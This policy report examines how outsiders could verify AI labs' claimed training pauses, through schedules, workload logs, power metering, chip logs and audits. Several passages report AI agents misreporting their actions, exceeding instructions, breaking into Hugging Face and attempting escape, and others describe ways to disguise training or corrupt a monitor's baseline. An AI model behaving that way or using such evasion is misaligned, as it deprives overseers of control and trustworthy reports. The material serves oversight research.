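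| Claim | What outsiders could confirm | What rests on the company's word alone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week RL pause | The break-in that preceded it, from Hugging Face's own evidence | That RL training stopped, its dates, and that the largest run was ready to start |
| OpenAI's September halt | One flaw found in the testing, from the public record on Brotli | What stopped, when it stopped, and that the fixes work |
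| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | That customers never got it | The test results, the plan to release it, and any internal use |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Nothing so far beyond the announcement | The November date, the staff moves, the security fixes, and that pretraining hasn't begun |

### Measuring a delay against a hidden schedule

Checking that a run is six weeks late requires knowing when it would otherwise have started, and Anthropic named only the month. A delay from November to January could last anywhere from less than five weeks (November 30 to January 1) to 13 weeks (November 1 to January 31). "At least six weeks" rules out the shortest of these delays, but the announcement came after November had ended, and the public never saw the date Anthropic is counting from.

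Even measuring a delay against the lab's own schedule can overstate it, because training runs slip for ordinary reasons. Suppose a lab plans to start on November 20, but its new chips won't be ready until December 18. If it then starts on January 4, it can truthfully report a delay of 45 days, though safety work caused only 17 of them.

Labs change their plans without explanation. In 2024 Anthropic's website described Claude 3.5 Opus as coming "later this year", but Understanding AI noticed that those words had disappeared by December. Bloomberg reported that the timetable had slipped. If Anthropic had called this a safety delay, nobody outside the company could have contradicted it. There is no sign that Anthropic is now presenting ordinary delays as safety delays, but outsiders could not tell if it were.

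The baseline problem also affects GPT-6.1 Astra. Labs presumably discard candidate models quite often, so outsiders can count withholding a model as restraint only if the lab would otherwise have released it.

### How a lab can make up the time

A lab can also recover part of a delay by moving its resources to something else. Help Net Security reported that in the week after OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the company's allocation of graphics chips (GPUs) to Astra-class models fell by about 59%, while its allocation to other classes of model rose by about 17%, which offset most of the decline.

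If Astra-class models had been using 25 of every 100 GPUs, their use would have fallen to about 10, and use by the other models would have risen from 75 to about 88. Total use would have dropped by only 2%, so someone looking only at OpenAI's total computing would hardly have noticed the restriction, even though Astra got much less compute.

Smaller experiments are another way to catch up. If a 12-week pretraining run starts six weeks late, but researchers use those weeks to find a method that needs 25% less compute, the run takes nine weeks and finishes only three weeks late. A lab can also shift effort to another stage of training. Anthropic's delay applies to pretraining, so the company could still use RL to improve its existing base models. OpenAI planned to do this with the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra.

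This doesn't make the smaller work suspect in itself. OpenAI said it needed small runs to test its safeguards, and it gave safety and alignment work priority when moving work to its more secure systems. Anthropic's transfer of staff out of pretraining and RL should make substitution harder, provided they stay away for the whole delay. An outsider would need to know what the smaller runs were for and how much compute they used.

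### Why withholding a release doesn't slow internal use

A lab may still be using a model that customers can't buy. In September Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day that its human researchers worked. Withholding the best model from customers would not slow that work, and could speed it up if it freed chips for research.

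Labs' internal use of unreleased models was already a concern in 2024. Anthropic used the unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus to improve a smaller model, and Understanding AI relayed a suggestion by SemiAnalysis that OpenAI was using an unreleased model called Orion to write training data for smaller models and judge their output. OpenAI reviews safety before internal use as well as before release, but it hasn't said publicly whether its staff used GPT-6.1 Astra for research after the release was cancelled. A checker should therefore ask about release and internal use separately. Anthropic treated them separately in its November announcement, which postponed some releases and limited internal use of one model.

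### What a checkable pause would need

A lab could make most of these claims checkable without publishing its secrets. It would need five things.

**A schedule lodged in advance.** Every quarter, the lab would give an outside body its planned start dates, the chips reserved for each run and the expected amount of compute. If it won't trust anyone with this, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the schedule, a short code computed from the text that would change if anyone altered a single character. The lab could reveal the schedule later, and anyone could recompute the code to confirm that it was the same document. (The lab should include some random text, or rivals could try likely dates until one matched.)

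A hash can't prove that the plan was sincere. A lab could submit an unrealistically early start date and then take credit for the delay. After a year or so, the outside body could compare the lab's past schedules with its actual start dates. If the lab's runs normally start three weeks late, a six-week delay should count as only about three weeks.

The lab would list the models and stages that have to stop, including internal use, and limit whatever continues. For example, smaller runs could be held to the average compute they used in the month before the pause. These terms would have kept the restriction on Astra while preventing the lab from moving Astra's chips to its other models.

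A lab could open its workload logs to an evaluator, and OpenAI has already built part of the system this would need. Its Control Room system gives every research workload a job ID, and the software that runs the models must check with Control Room before generating any output, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. An evaluator could compare those jobs with the list of work covered by the pause or delay. Because Control Room governs model output, the evaluator would also need records of which chips were pretraining a model. Detecting unlogged work would require independent evidence from chips and power use.

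The evaluator must also be free to publish the answer. When METR and Redwood attacked OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer, OpenAI got a 61-page report but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators also had not verified OpenAI's fixes. These terms might be tolerable for a list of security flaws, but they would be useless for checking a pause, because a single hidden exception could change the answer. thezvi thinks labs are not giving embedded evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator checking a pause needs less access than that, only the job records, along with permission to say whether the covered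 work stopped between two dates.

Before the pause begins, or in its first days if there is an emergency, the lab would write a **resumption test** stating which results would allow it to restart and which would not. OpenAI's condition in September was half of such a test, because closing the DNS gap is a result, but a promise to do more red-teaming can be kept whatever the red team finds. Anthropic's condition, that it must be satisfied with its progress, is weaker still because only Anthropic can know whether it is satisfied.

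**A public closing report** would give the dates, the exceptions, the test results and any weaknesses the lab had not fixed. OpenAI's October post included much of this and is the best example so far, but it came three weeks after training had restarted, too late for anyone to object. A lab could easily publish a short notice on the day of the restart and the details later.

### The 14-day wait and the proposed legal wait

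Amodei has also proposed a legal version of Anthropic's 14-day wait, initially lasting 60 to 90 days. Such a wait avoids the baseline problem because it runs from the day a model finishes training to the day the lab first uses it to develop a successor. It can be checked without knowing what the lab would otherwise have done. The rest of the design would still apply.

| Part | Anthropic's 14-day wait | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days |
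|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Anthropic registers the day each model finishes training | Every lab notifies a regulator on that day |
| Covered work | Anthropic lists the banned uses, such as writing research code, making training data and scoring other models | The law defines them in the same way for every lab |
| Logs | Embedded evaluators look for the first banned job that used the model | The regulator or a licensed auditor can demand the records |
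| Resumption test | Named tests, with a result that would extend the wait | The regulator can extend the wait after a bad result |
| Closing report | A short notice for each model | The same notice, with penalties for false statements |

If "newly trained" means that pretraining has finished, a lab could spend the next 14 days on RL, and the wait would end before there was a finished model to examine. The wait should start when the lab has the exact version that researchers intend to use, and restart if further training changes it substantially. A lab would also need a fixed rule for deciding which models advance its capabilities, such as including every model that beats the lab's previous best on a named index.

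Whether two weeks is long enough depends on what Anthropic looks for. The false tip to the police went unnoticed for 72 days, and OpenAI's agents had their message board for about two months before the Hugging Face break-in. A team concentrating on one model should find problems faster, but some may appear only after long use. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow a more thorough outside review, but it would also be more expensive, which gives labs a stronger motive to argue that a particular use isn't covered.

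How much a wait slows a lab depends on how often it finishes a better model. If that happens every 40 days, a 14-day wait keeps its researchers on the previous model for 35% of the time. A 60-day wait would always keep them one or two models behind, and a 90-day wait two or three. Waiting would slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next, which is the process Amodei wants to limit, but the older models could still speed up research.

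### Commitment or convenience

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the August pause as a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes her argument that pacing means labs giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. The September halt fits that description well. When an assumption in its safety case failed, OpenAI stopped a broad range of work until it had made repairs. Publishing the dated safety case would show that OpenAI had written down the assumption before the model broke it.

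The withheld release is weaker evidence. Altman attributed it to the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its actions and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. The decision therefore gives little indication of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers badly wanted.

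Anthropic didn't have to delay. Its current policy doesn't require a delay when rivals are close behind, and it had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks earlier. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to hurt the company much. The rise doesn't establish a motive, since share prices move for many reasons and Anthropic had already completed its offering.

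The setback from a pause is also easy to overstate. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR put Anthropic's recent progress at 1.9 times its old pace. If all progress stopped for six weeks in a year, Anthropic would still average about 1.7 times its old pace over that year. It has stopped only part of its work. OpenAI says its September halt came at "a real competitive cost" but has published no figure.

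Both companies have also been selective about when they disclose a pause. In mid-August, according to Axios, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. About two weeks later, it revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents it reported in July. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called such changes a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

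A pause can be useful even when it serves the lab's own interests. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. But a discretionary pause is a poor guide to what the lab will do when stopping is expensive and its staff and investors want it to continue. A written trigger is a better guide, and of the four cases, only the September halt came close to having one.

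Anthropic could still make its delay much easier to check. If it starts pretraining in January, it can publish the standard it set for itself, the evidence that it met that standard, and the exact date in November when it had planned to start. Its embedded evaluators could confirm that date if they saw it in a schedule before the announcement.

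## Evidence from chips, power and training records

To detect work that a lab leaves out of its logs, someone has to examine the machines. A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, along with buildings, cooling and enough electricity for a small city, all of which are hard to hide. Anyone can estimate a site's computing capacity from public evidence alone, but finding out what the chips did requires the lab to allow a meter on its power supply or share records saved during training.

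### Satellite images, permits and company accounts

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres, which it finds through news reports, permits and satellite images. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has banks of cooling fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, all visible from above. The researchers count the cooling units and estimate how much heat they can remove, then use that to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw. In the US, operators normally need an air quality permit for diesel generators. The permit usually gives the number and size of the generators, which provides a second estimate of the power.

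At Google's site in Omaha, the images showed seven cooling towers with two large fans each. The researchers used these to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. The same method gave 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for the building, because the researchers had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. They therefore look for several sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they had six, which gave figures from 139 to 190 MW per building, and they settled on 147 MW. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when it estimates 100 MW, the true value should usually be between 71 and 140 MW.

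Satellite images also help check what companies say they are building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that permits and company publications are not enough by themselves, and that images add independent verification.

According to Epoch AI, in December 2026 the database covered 96 sites with 15.1 GW of computing equipment, an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). The database is the best public list, but it is probably missing 21% to 70% of the world's capacity.

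Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had the most power, at 1,037 MW. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis had less power (946 MW) but more computing capacity, equal to about 1.11 million Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle. Ranking the two sites by power would therefore give the wrong order for computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten.

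Chip sales are another public source of evidence. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales from their reported revenue, though it warns that its sales figures are often significantly uncertain. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that Broadcom had shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter, but twice the total computing power because the newer chips were faster, so counting chips alone would have understated the growth.

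Connecting this hardware to a particular lab is much harder. Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, and their contracts with the owners are often secret. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes separate estimates of how much hardware each developer uses for research, training and serving customers. These estimates are better when a lab shares data. OpenAI, for example, disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converted into the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million chips.

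### Turning chips into training compute

An estimate of the number of chips leads to an estimate of training compute:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the arithmetic of training. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose satellite images suggest that a building can supply 174 MW to its computing equipment, and that its chips are rated at 1,000 watts each. Servers also contain processors, memory and networking, so for many chip types Epoch AI multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74, which gives 1,740 watts per chip here. The building would then hold about 100,000 chips. If each can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and the lab trains at 40% utilisation for six weeks (3,628,800 seconds), the run uses 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,628,800, or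 about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Chips | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30% | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 40% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 50% | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 71,000 (1.4 times fewer) | 30% | 0.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 140,000 (1.4 times more) | 50% | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

Uncertainty about utilisation alone can change the compute estimate by a quarter in either direction. With the usual error in the power estimate included, the highest estimate is more than three times the lowest. A US executive order used to require reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. With 100,000 chips, this run would exceed that threshold if utilisation was above 28%, but an outsider cannot tell whether it was.

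Estimates of training compute also depend on the number format. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use. An outsider who assumed the wrong format would be off by a factor of two from that alone.

The dates of the run may be the weakest part of the estimate. At 40% utilisation and 8-bit speed, all of Colossus 2 working together could do 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 46 hours. From space, two days of training would look the same as two days of answering customers' questions.

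Outside estimates are more reliable for ruling out large training runs. Even at an impossible 100% utilisation, the 100,000 chips in the example could do only 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations in six weeks. If the legal limit were 10²⁷, an outsider could be fairly confident that the lab had not exceeded it in that time using this building alone. But the lab could have used several buildings, so the outsider would need to know about all of them.

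### Telling training from serving users

Training and inference draw power differently because only training updates the model's weights. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier needed five seconds of current data to distinguish training, inference and everything else with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The weight update was the most recognisable part.

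They also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. When trained on the other disguises, the classifier detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It detected the hardest one 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule that detects the brief dip in power during a weight update. The four disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

Putting a probe on every chip would be a heavy demand on a lab with a million chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether one meter for a whole facility could be enough. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the power use of the whole building rises and falls with that cycle. On simulated data, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute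 periods. At that rate, a facility with no training run would set off about three alarms a day, so they also designed a stricter test that combines a full day of readings. It detected 87% of runs that used the best disguise they found. In small experiments, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train the model equally well.

These results are encouraging, but the method detects a regular rhythm in power use, and some ordinary work, such as processing large batches of requests offline, also has one. Batteries that smooth a building's power could hide the rhythm unless the meter sits between them and the chips. The data also came from a model of a data centre, because real measurements at that scale are proprietary.

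Such a meter would only partly show whether Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run until January. If the company declared that a cluster was only serving customers, it would need to explain any signs of training there in December. But smaller research projects are continuing, and some probably involve training. The method can't identify which run produced a rhythm or how large that run is.

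*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require examples of cheating. The inspector first records the chip doing its permitted work, then flags anything that looks different. In a test on one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

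The recording is the weak point, because if the operator secretly trains during about 5% of the part used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor can miss hidden training completely while appearing to work normally. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with training they had arranged themselves. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, and the work might be harmless. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation but doesn't by itself prove a violation.

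Neither of the experiments on real chips included reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap, because chips do the same work during much of reinforcement learning as they do during inference.

Power readings are much worse at measuring how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100 varied by a factor of about 25, mainly with the number format. Even within one format it varied twofold, mostly with the values being multiplied. An operator can therefore do the declared work using less energy and use the energy saved for other computing.

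In the worst case, the power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could have done in its declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. This is a cautious upper bound, but one schedule the researchers constructed would have hidden at least 0.41 times that maximum. If the inspector could also re-run the declared work and measure the energy it needed, the bound fell to as low as 0.059. On a cluster capable of 10²⁶ operations, an inspector with only the power readings could miss a frontier-scale run, while re-running the declared work could reduce the largest run that might be missed to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A power meter is therefore much more useful when the inspector also has the training records.

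### Shavit's proposal

The idea of checking those records against the chips comes largely from Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model from 2022). Shavit wanted governments to be able to check whether a lab or country was following rules on large training runs, even if it was determined to cheat. The proposal has three parts.

**Chip logs.** A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a portion of the weights. At random moments, software built into the chip would save a copy of that portion and record its hash, so that any later change to the copy could be detected. If the timing were predictable, the operator could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

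The lab would keep a **training transcript**, which contains the data in the order the model saw it, the training settings, and checkpoints (copies of the whole model saved at intervals). An inspector who found a hash of a model's weights on a chip could then demand the transcript of the run that produced those weights.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector would check only a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, the inspector would start from the earlier checkpoint, repeat the training steps that led to the later one and compare the result with it. Small differences in how chips do arithmetic prevent an exact match, so the two only have to agree within a set tolerance.

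Governments would keep a registry that tracks each chip from the factory to its owner, so that the inspector could pick chips at random from a complete list. The small number of factories makes this more feasible. In 2023, fewer than two dozen in the world could make chips that were advanced enough.

Random selection keeps the number of inspections fairly low. If a forbidden run used half of a lab's chips, four chips chosen at random would include at least one of them 94% of the time. Not every chip will have saved a copy at the right moment, so inspectors would need to check more than four. Shavit calculates that if an owner of 100,000 H100s carried out a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, inspecting about 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching it within a month. About 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021, would be enough to catch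 a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in a world with ten million more advanced chips.

Shavit acknowledges large gaps in the design. Many of the chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Nobody had a proven way to stop a lab from constructing a false transcript that passes the test, and researchers had already fooled an earlier version of the method. One defence is to make the lab commit to its data before training starts, when it can't yet know what weights will result. But this is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts become the training data.

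### What researchers have built since

*SciCheck* (2026) makes the re-running step more precise. The developer divides a run into short segments and publishes a single hash that covers all the checkpoints from each pass through the data. A public random number, such as one taken from the next block of a blockchain, then determines which segments the verifier will re-run. Because the segments are chosen after the hash is published, the developer can't prepare them specially. The developer can delete the others, which saves a lot of storage because a checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes.

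*OVIG* (2026) links the segments into a chain, so each one starts where the previous one ends. A developer can't alter one checkpoint without affecting the segments on both sides. Longer segments mean fewer checkpoints to store, but each check takes more work.

The number of segments to re-run depends on the kind of cheating. If 5% of the segments are false and re-running a false segment always exposes it, checking 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, the chance falls to 6%. Random checks will therefore probably catch a lab that invented much of its run, but miss one that briefly trained on forbidden data.

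A third project, *AIBoMGen* (2026), is a working prototype of a platform that runs a training job and automatically produces a signed record of the data, settings and resulting model. Anyone can later check the signatures and hashes for tampering. So far it handles only simple prediction tasks on tables and images, which are tiny compared with a frontier training run. A lab would also have to train on a platform it didn't control.

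On-chip logging is further off. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated its feasibility as medium and estimated it would take one to five years.

A lab could already support a claim that it had delayed a training run. Pretraining starts from random weights, which a computer generates from a short number called a seed. If Anthropic took the seed for its next model from a public random number published in January, and later let an evaluator re-run the first segment of training, the evaluator could confirm that the run had not started before the number was published, without seeing Anthropic's original schedule. This wouldn't prove that Anthropic had trained nothing else in the meantime.

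### Computing that nobody declared

Methods that start from a declared training run cannot by themselves show that a developer has declared every run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates confirming what a developer declares from showing that nothing is missing. The second task requires accounting for all the work in known data centres and establishing that there are no hidden ones.

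The methods have to support one another. Inspectors can re-run the declared work to confirm it, then use a meter to check whether that work explains the power used. Baker and colleagues also suggest tapping the cables between chips, so that inspectors can compare the data the chips exchange with the work the lab has declared. They think governments could eventually build several largely independent layers of checks, but warn that it will probably be possible to evade the technical ones until much more research and testing has been done. Experiments since then have covered single chips and simulated buildings.

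Metering works only at data centres that are known to exist. A very large hidden one would be hard to conceal from satellites. Smaller ones are easier to miss, and Epoch AI says sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. A lab could also rent capacity in another company's data centre, where public evidence would show the owner but not necessarily the user.

Even a perfect count of operations would not show how fast AI is improving. If a lab's algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a training run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP produces what would have taken 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year earlier. The chips and the electricity bill would be the same as for a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the improvement. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration, so someone who watched only the company's hardware would have missed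 what changed.

### Checking without seeing the secrets

A training transcript contains nearly everything a rival would want, including the data, the methods and the model itself. Even a probe that measures electrical current may reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and have reconstructed users' text from the way some models divide up their work. A lab would have good reason to object to an inspector's probe on chips that serve customers, but a slow power meter for the whole building should reveal much less.

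Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides have examined and that have no connection to the outside world. The lab first gives the inspector only hashes of its transcript. Later it loads the transcript itself into the cluster, which checks that the hashes match, re-runs the chosen segments and tests whether the run obeyed the rules. The inspector learns whether each check passed but never sees the data or the weights.

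A yes-or-no answer works best for a rule with a clear threshold, such as "this run used less than 10²⁶ FLOP". It works much less well for judging whether a lab's safeguards were adequate, because a reviewer needs to see the reasoning. The two sides must also agree on the tests in advance and decide what happens after a "no", since a faulty chip or too tight a tolerance could fail an honest lab. Both sides also have to trust the cluster, but the inspector may suspect the lab of tampering with it, and the lab may suspect that it leaks information.

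Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if the inspector asks enough questions. If inspectors can ask whether a training run used more than any amount of compute they choose, each answer can halve the range of possible values, and 20 answers can narrow it to about a millionth of its original width. The agreement should therefore specify the questions as well as the form of the answers.

Monitoring every chip raises a wider privacy concern, because it could let a government monitor far more than frontier training. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, and Shavit excludes personal computers. Those limits protect most researchers and all ordinary users, but they leave small training runs unchecked, including ones that modify an existing powerful model.

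## Audits, laws and staff who report breaches

Reading a power meter or re-running a segment of training can answer a narrow question about computing. To judge whether a lab's safeguards are adequate, someone has to read the lab's reasoning, question its staff and reach a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Auditors already do this in finance, where companies, like AI labs, hold the records and have a stake in the audit's outcome. Laws can require an audit, punish false statements and protect employees who reveal what an auditor missed.

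### How an audit works

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give a detailed plan for auditing AI companies. Many of these researchers work for organisations that test or audit AI, including METR, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. But they are frank about what each kind of audit would miss.

To audit OpenAI's promise to review a new model's safety before staff start using it, the auditor and the company first agree on the **scope**, meaning which models, months and risks the audit will cover. A narrow scope can produce a result that is accurate but misleading. An audit of only the models OpenAI was selling in July 2026 could have ended in a good report while a research prototype was breaking into Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company, including its internal models, computing hardware and decision-making.

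The **criteria** define a pass. They might require that a named leader signed the review before the first staff job ran on the model, and that the team had fixed each serious problem or recorded why it hadn't. Requiring only that a review took place is weaker. The auditor should write the criteria down before seeing any results, or the standard may shift to match what the company did. Frontier AI has no generally accepted set of detailed criteria yet, so auditors have to draw on laws, industry practice and the company's own promises.

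To apply the criteria, the auditor needs access to the signed reviews, the reviewers and the logs of staff jobs. A lab can protect its secrets by having auditors work on its premises. If the lab refuses a request without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

Auditors can rarely read everything, so they rely on **sampling**. Suppose OpenAI moved 40 model versions into internal use in a year, four of them without the review. An auditor who checks 10 at random from OpenAI's list of versions has a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four, and one who checks 20 has a 95% chance. But if OpenAI left those four off the list, no sample from it would include them. The auditor must therefore first test whether the list is complete, for example by comparing it with records of which models ran on the company's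 chips.

The auditor then writes up the **findings**. The company sees a draft and can correct factual errors, and its remaining objections go on the record. In the **opinion**, the auditor states an overall conclusion and how much confidence it deserves. Financial auditors can give a clean opinion, qualify it with a specific exception, conclude that the accounts are wrong, or decline to give an opinion because they saw too little. An AI auditor could use the same standard forms.

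The last step is **publication**. Under the plan, the company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary of its scope, level of confidence and conclusions. The auditor would confirm that the summary is fair. The auditor's opinion would lapse after an important change, such as one to the model or its safeguards, because a lab can alter either within days.

### Four levels of assurance

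Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a quick check from a thorough one. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests | Abilities that are hard to draw out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
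| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, computing records, full safety cases, staff from several teams | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, practice that departs from policy | Anything outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models and all relevant staff, records and decisions | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
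| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend the first level for every frontier developer and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought the third might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

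The level of an audit matters a great deal for controlled scaling. An auditor at the second level could confirm that OpenAI reviewed a particular model before releasing it. Confirming that a lab had paused all its large training runs would take the third level, the first at which an auditor could expect to find an undisclosed run. METR's November study of Anthropic was similar to the second level in length and access, but METR was estimating the pace of research, so it gave no opinion on whether Anthropic had kept its promises.

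Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### Following a procedure and reducing a risk

If the auditor found that all 40 safety reviews took place on time, that would show that OpenAI had followed its procedure, but not that the reviews could stop a dangerous model.

In the September 20 incident, OpenAI's monitor raised the alarm, but the automatic shutdown failed. An auditor checking the paperwork beforehand would have found a monitor, a rule about alerts and staff on call, whereas one who staged an alert and timed the shutdown might have found the fault.

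Checking whether a safeguard reduces risk therefore usually requires a test that it could fail. METR and Redwood Research did this when they attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found new vulnerabilities. Even if testers stage 100 independent escape attempts and the safeguards stop them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a model that made 1,000 similar attempts might succeed about 30 times. A model may also try something that the testers didn't.

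Auditors can adapt an established type of audit to include such tests. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new service that combines SOC 2, a standard examination of a company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies will optimise for any measure that becomes a target, and that rigid standards can reduce an audit to box-ticking.

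### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the one-page document creates no legal duty. It sets out four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment.
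2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The third layer mostly concerns procedure. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company could therefore pass with weak controls, as long as they worked as intended.

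Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord with the agreements the US government negotiates over foreign investments, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. It objects that the signatories merely "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, a statement nobody could prove false. This objection is largely fair, but the accord also says that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. A signatory that never hired an auditor would have broken its word, but would face no penalty under the accord.

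The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The table follows the White House statement, as given in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). (The statement names SpaceX, which now owns xAI.)

| Date | Commitment | Strength of the wording | Must the company tell the public? |
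|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Agreed to | No |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Agreed to | No |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process and timeline for putting controls in place | Agreed to | Yes |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Committed to | No |
| January 31, 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Will aim to | No |

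On January 1, an outsider will therefore be able to check only one of the three December commitments without further help from the companies. The accord sets no date for completing an audit, which is much harder than hiring an auditor. Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover.

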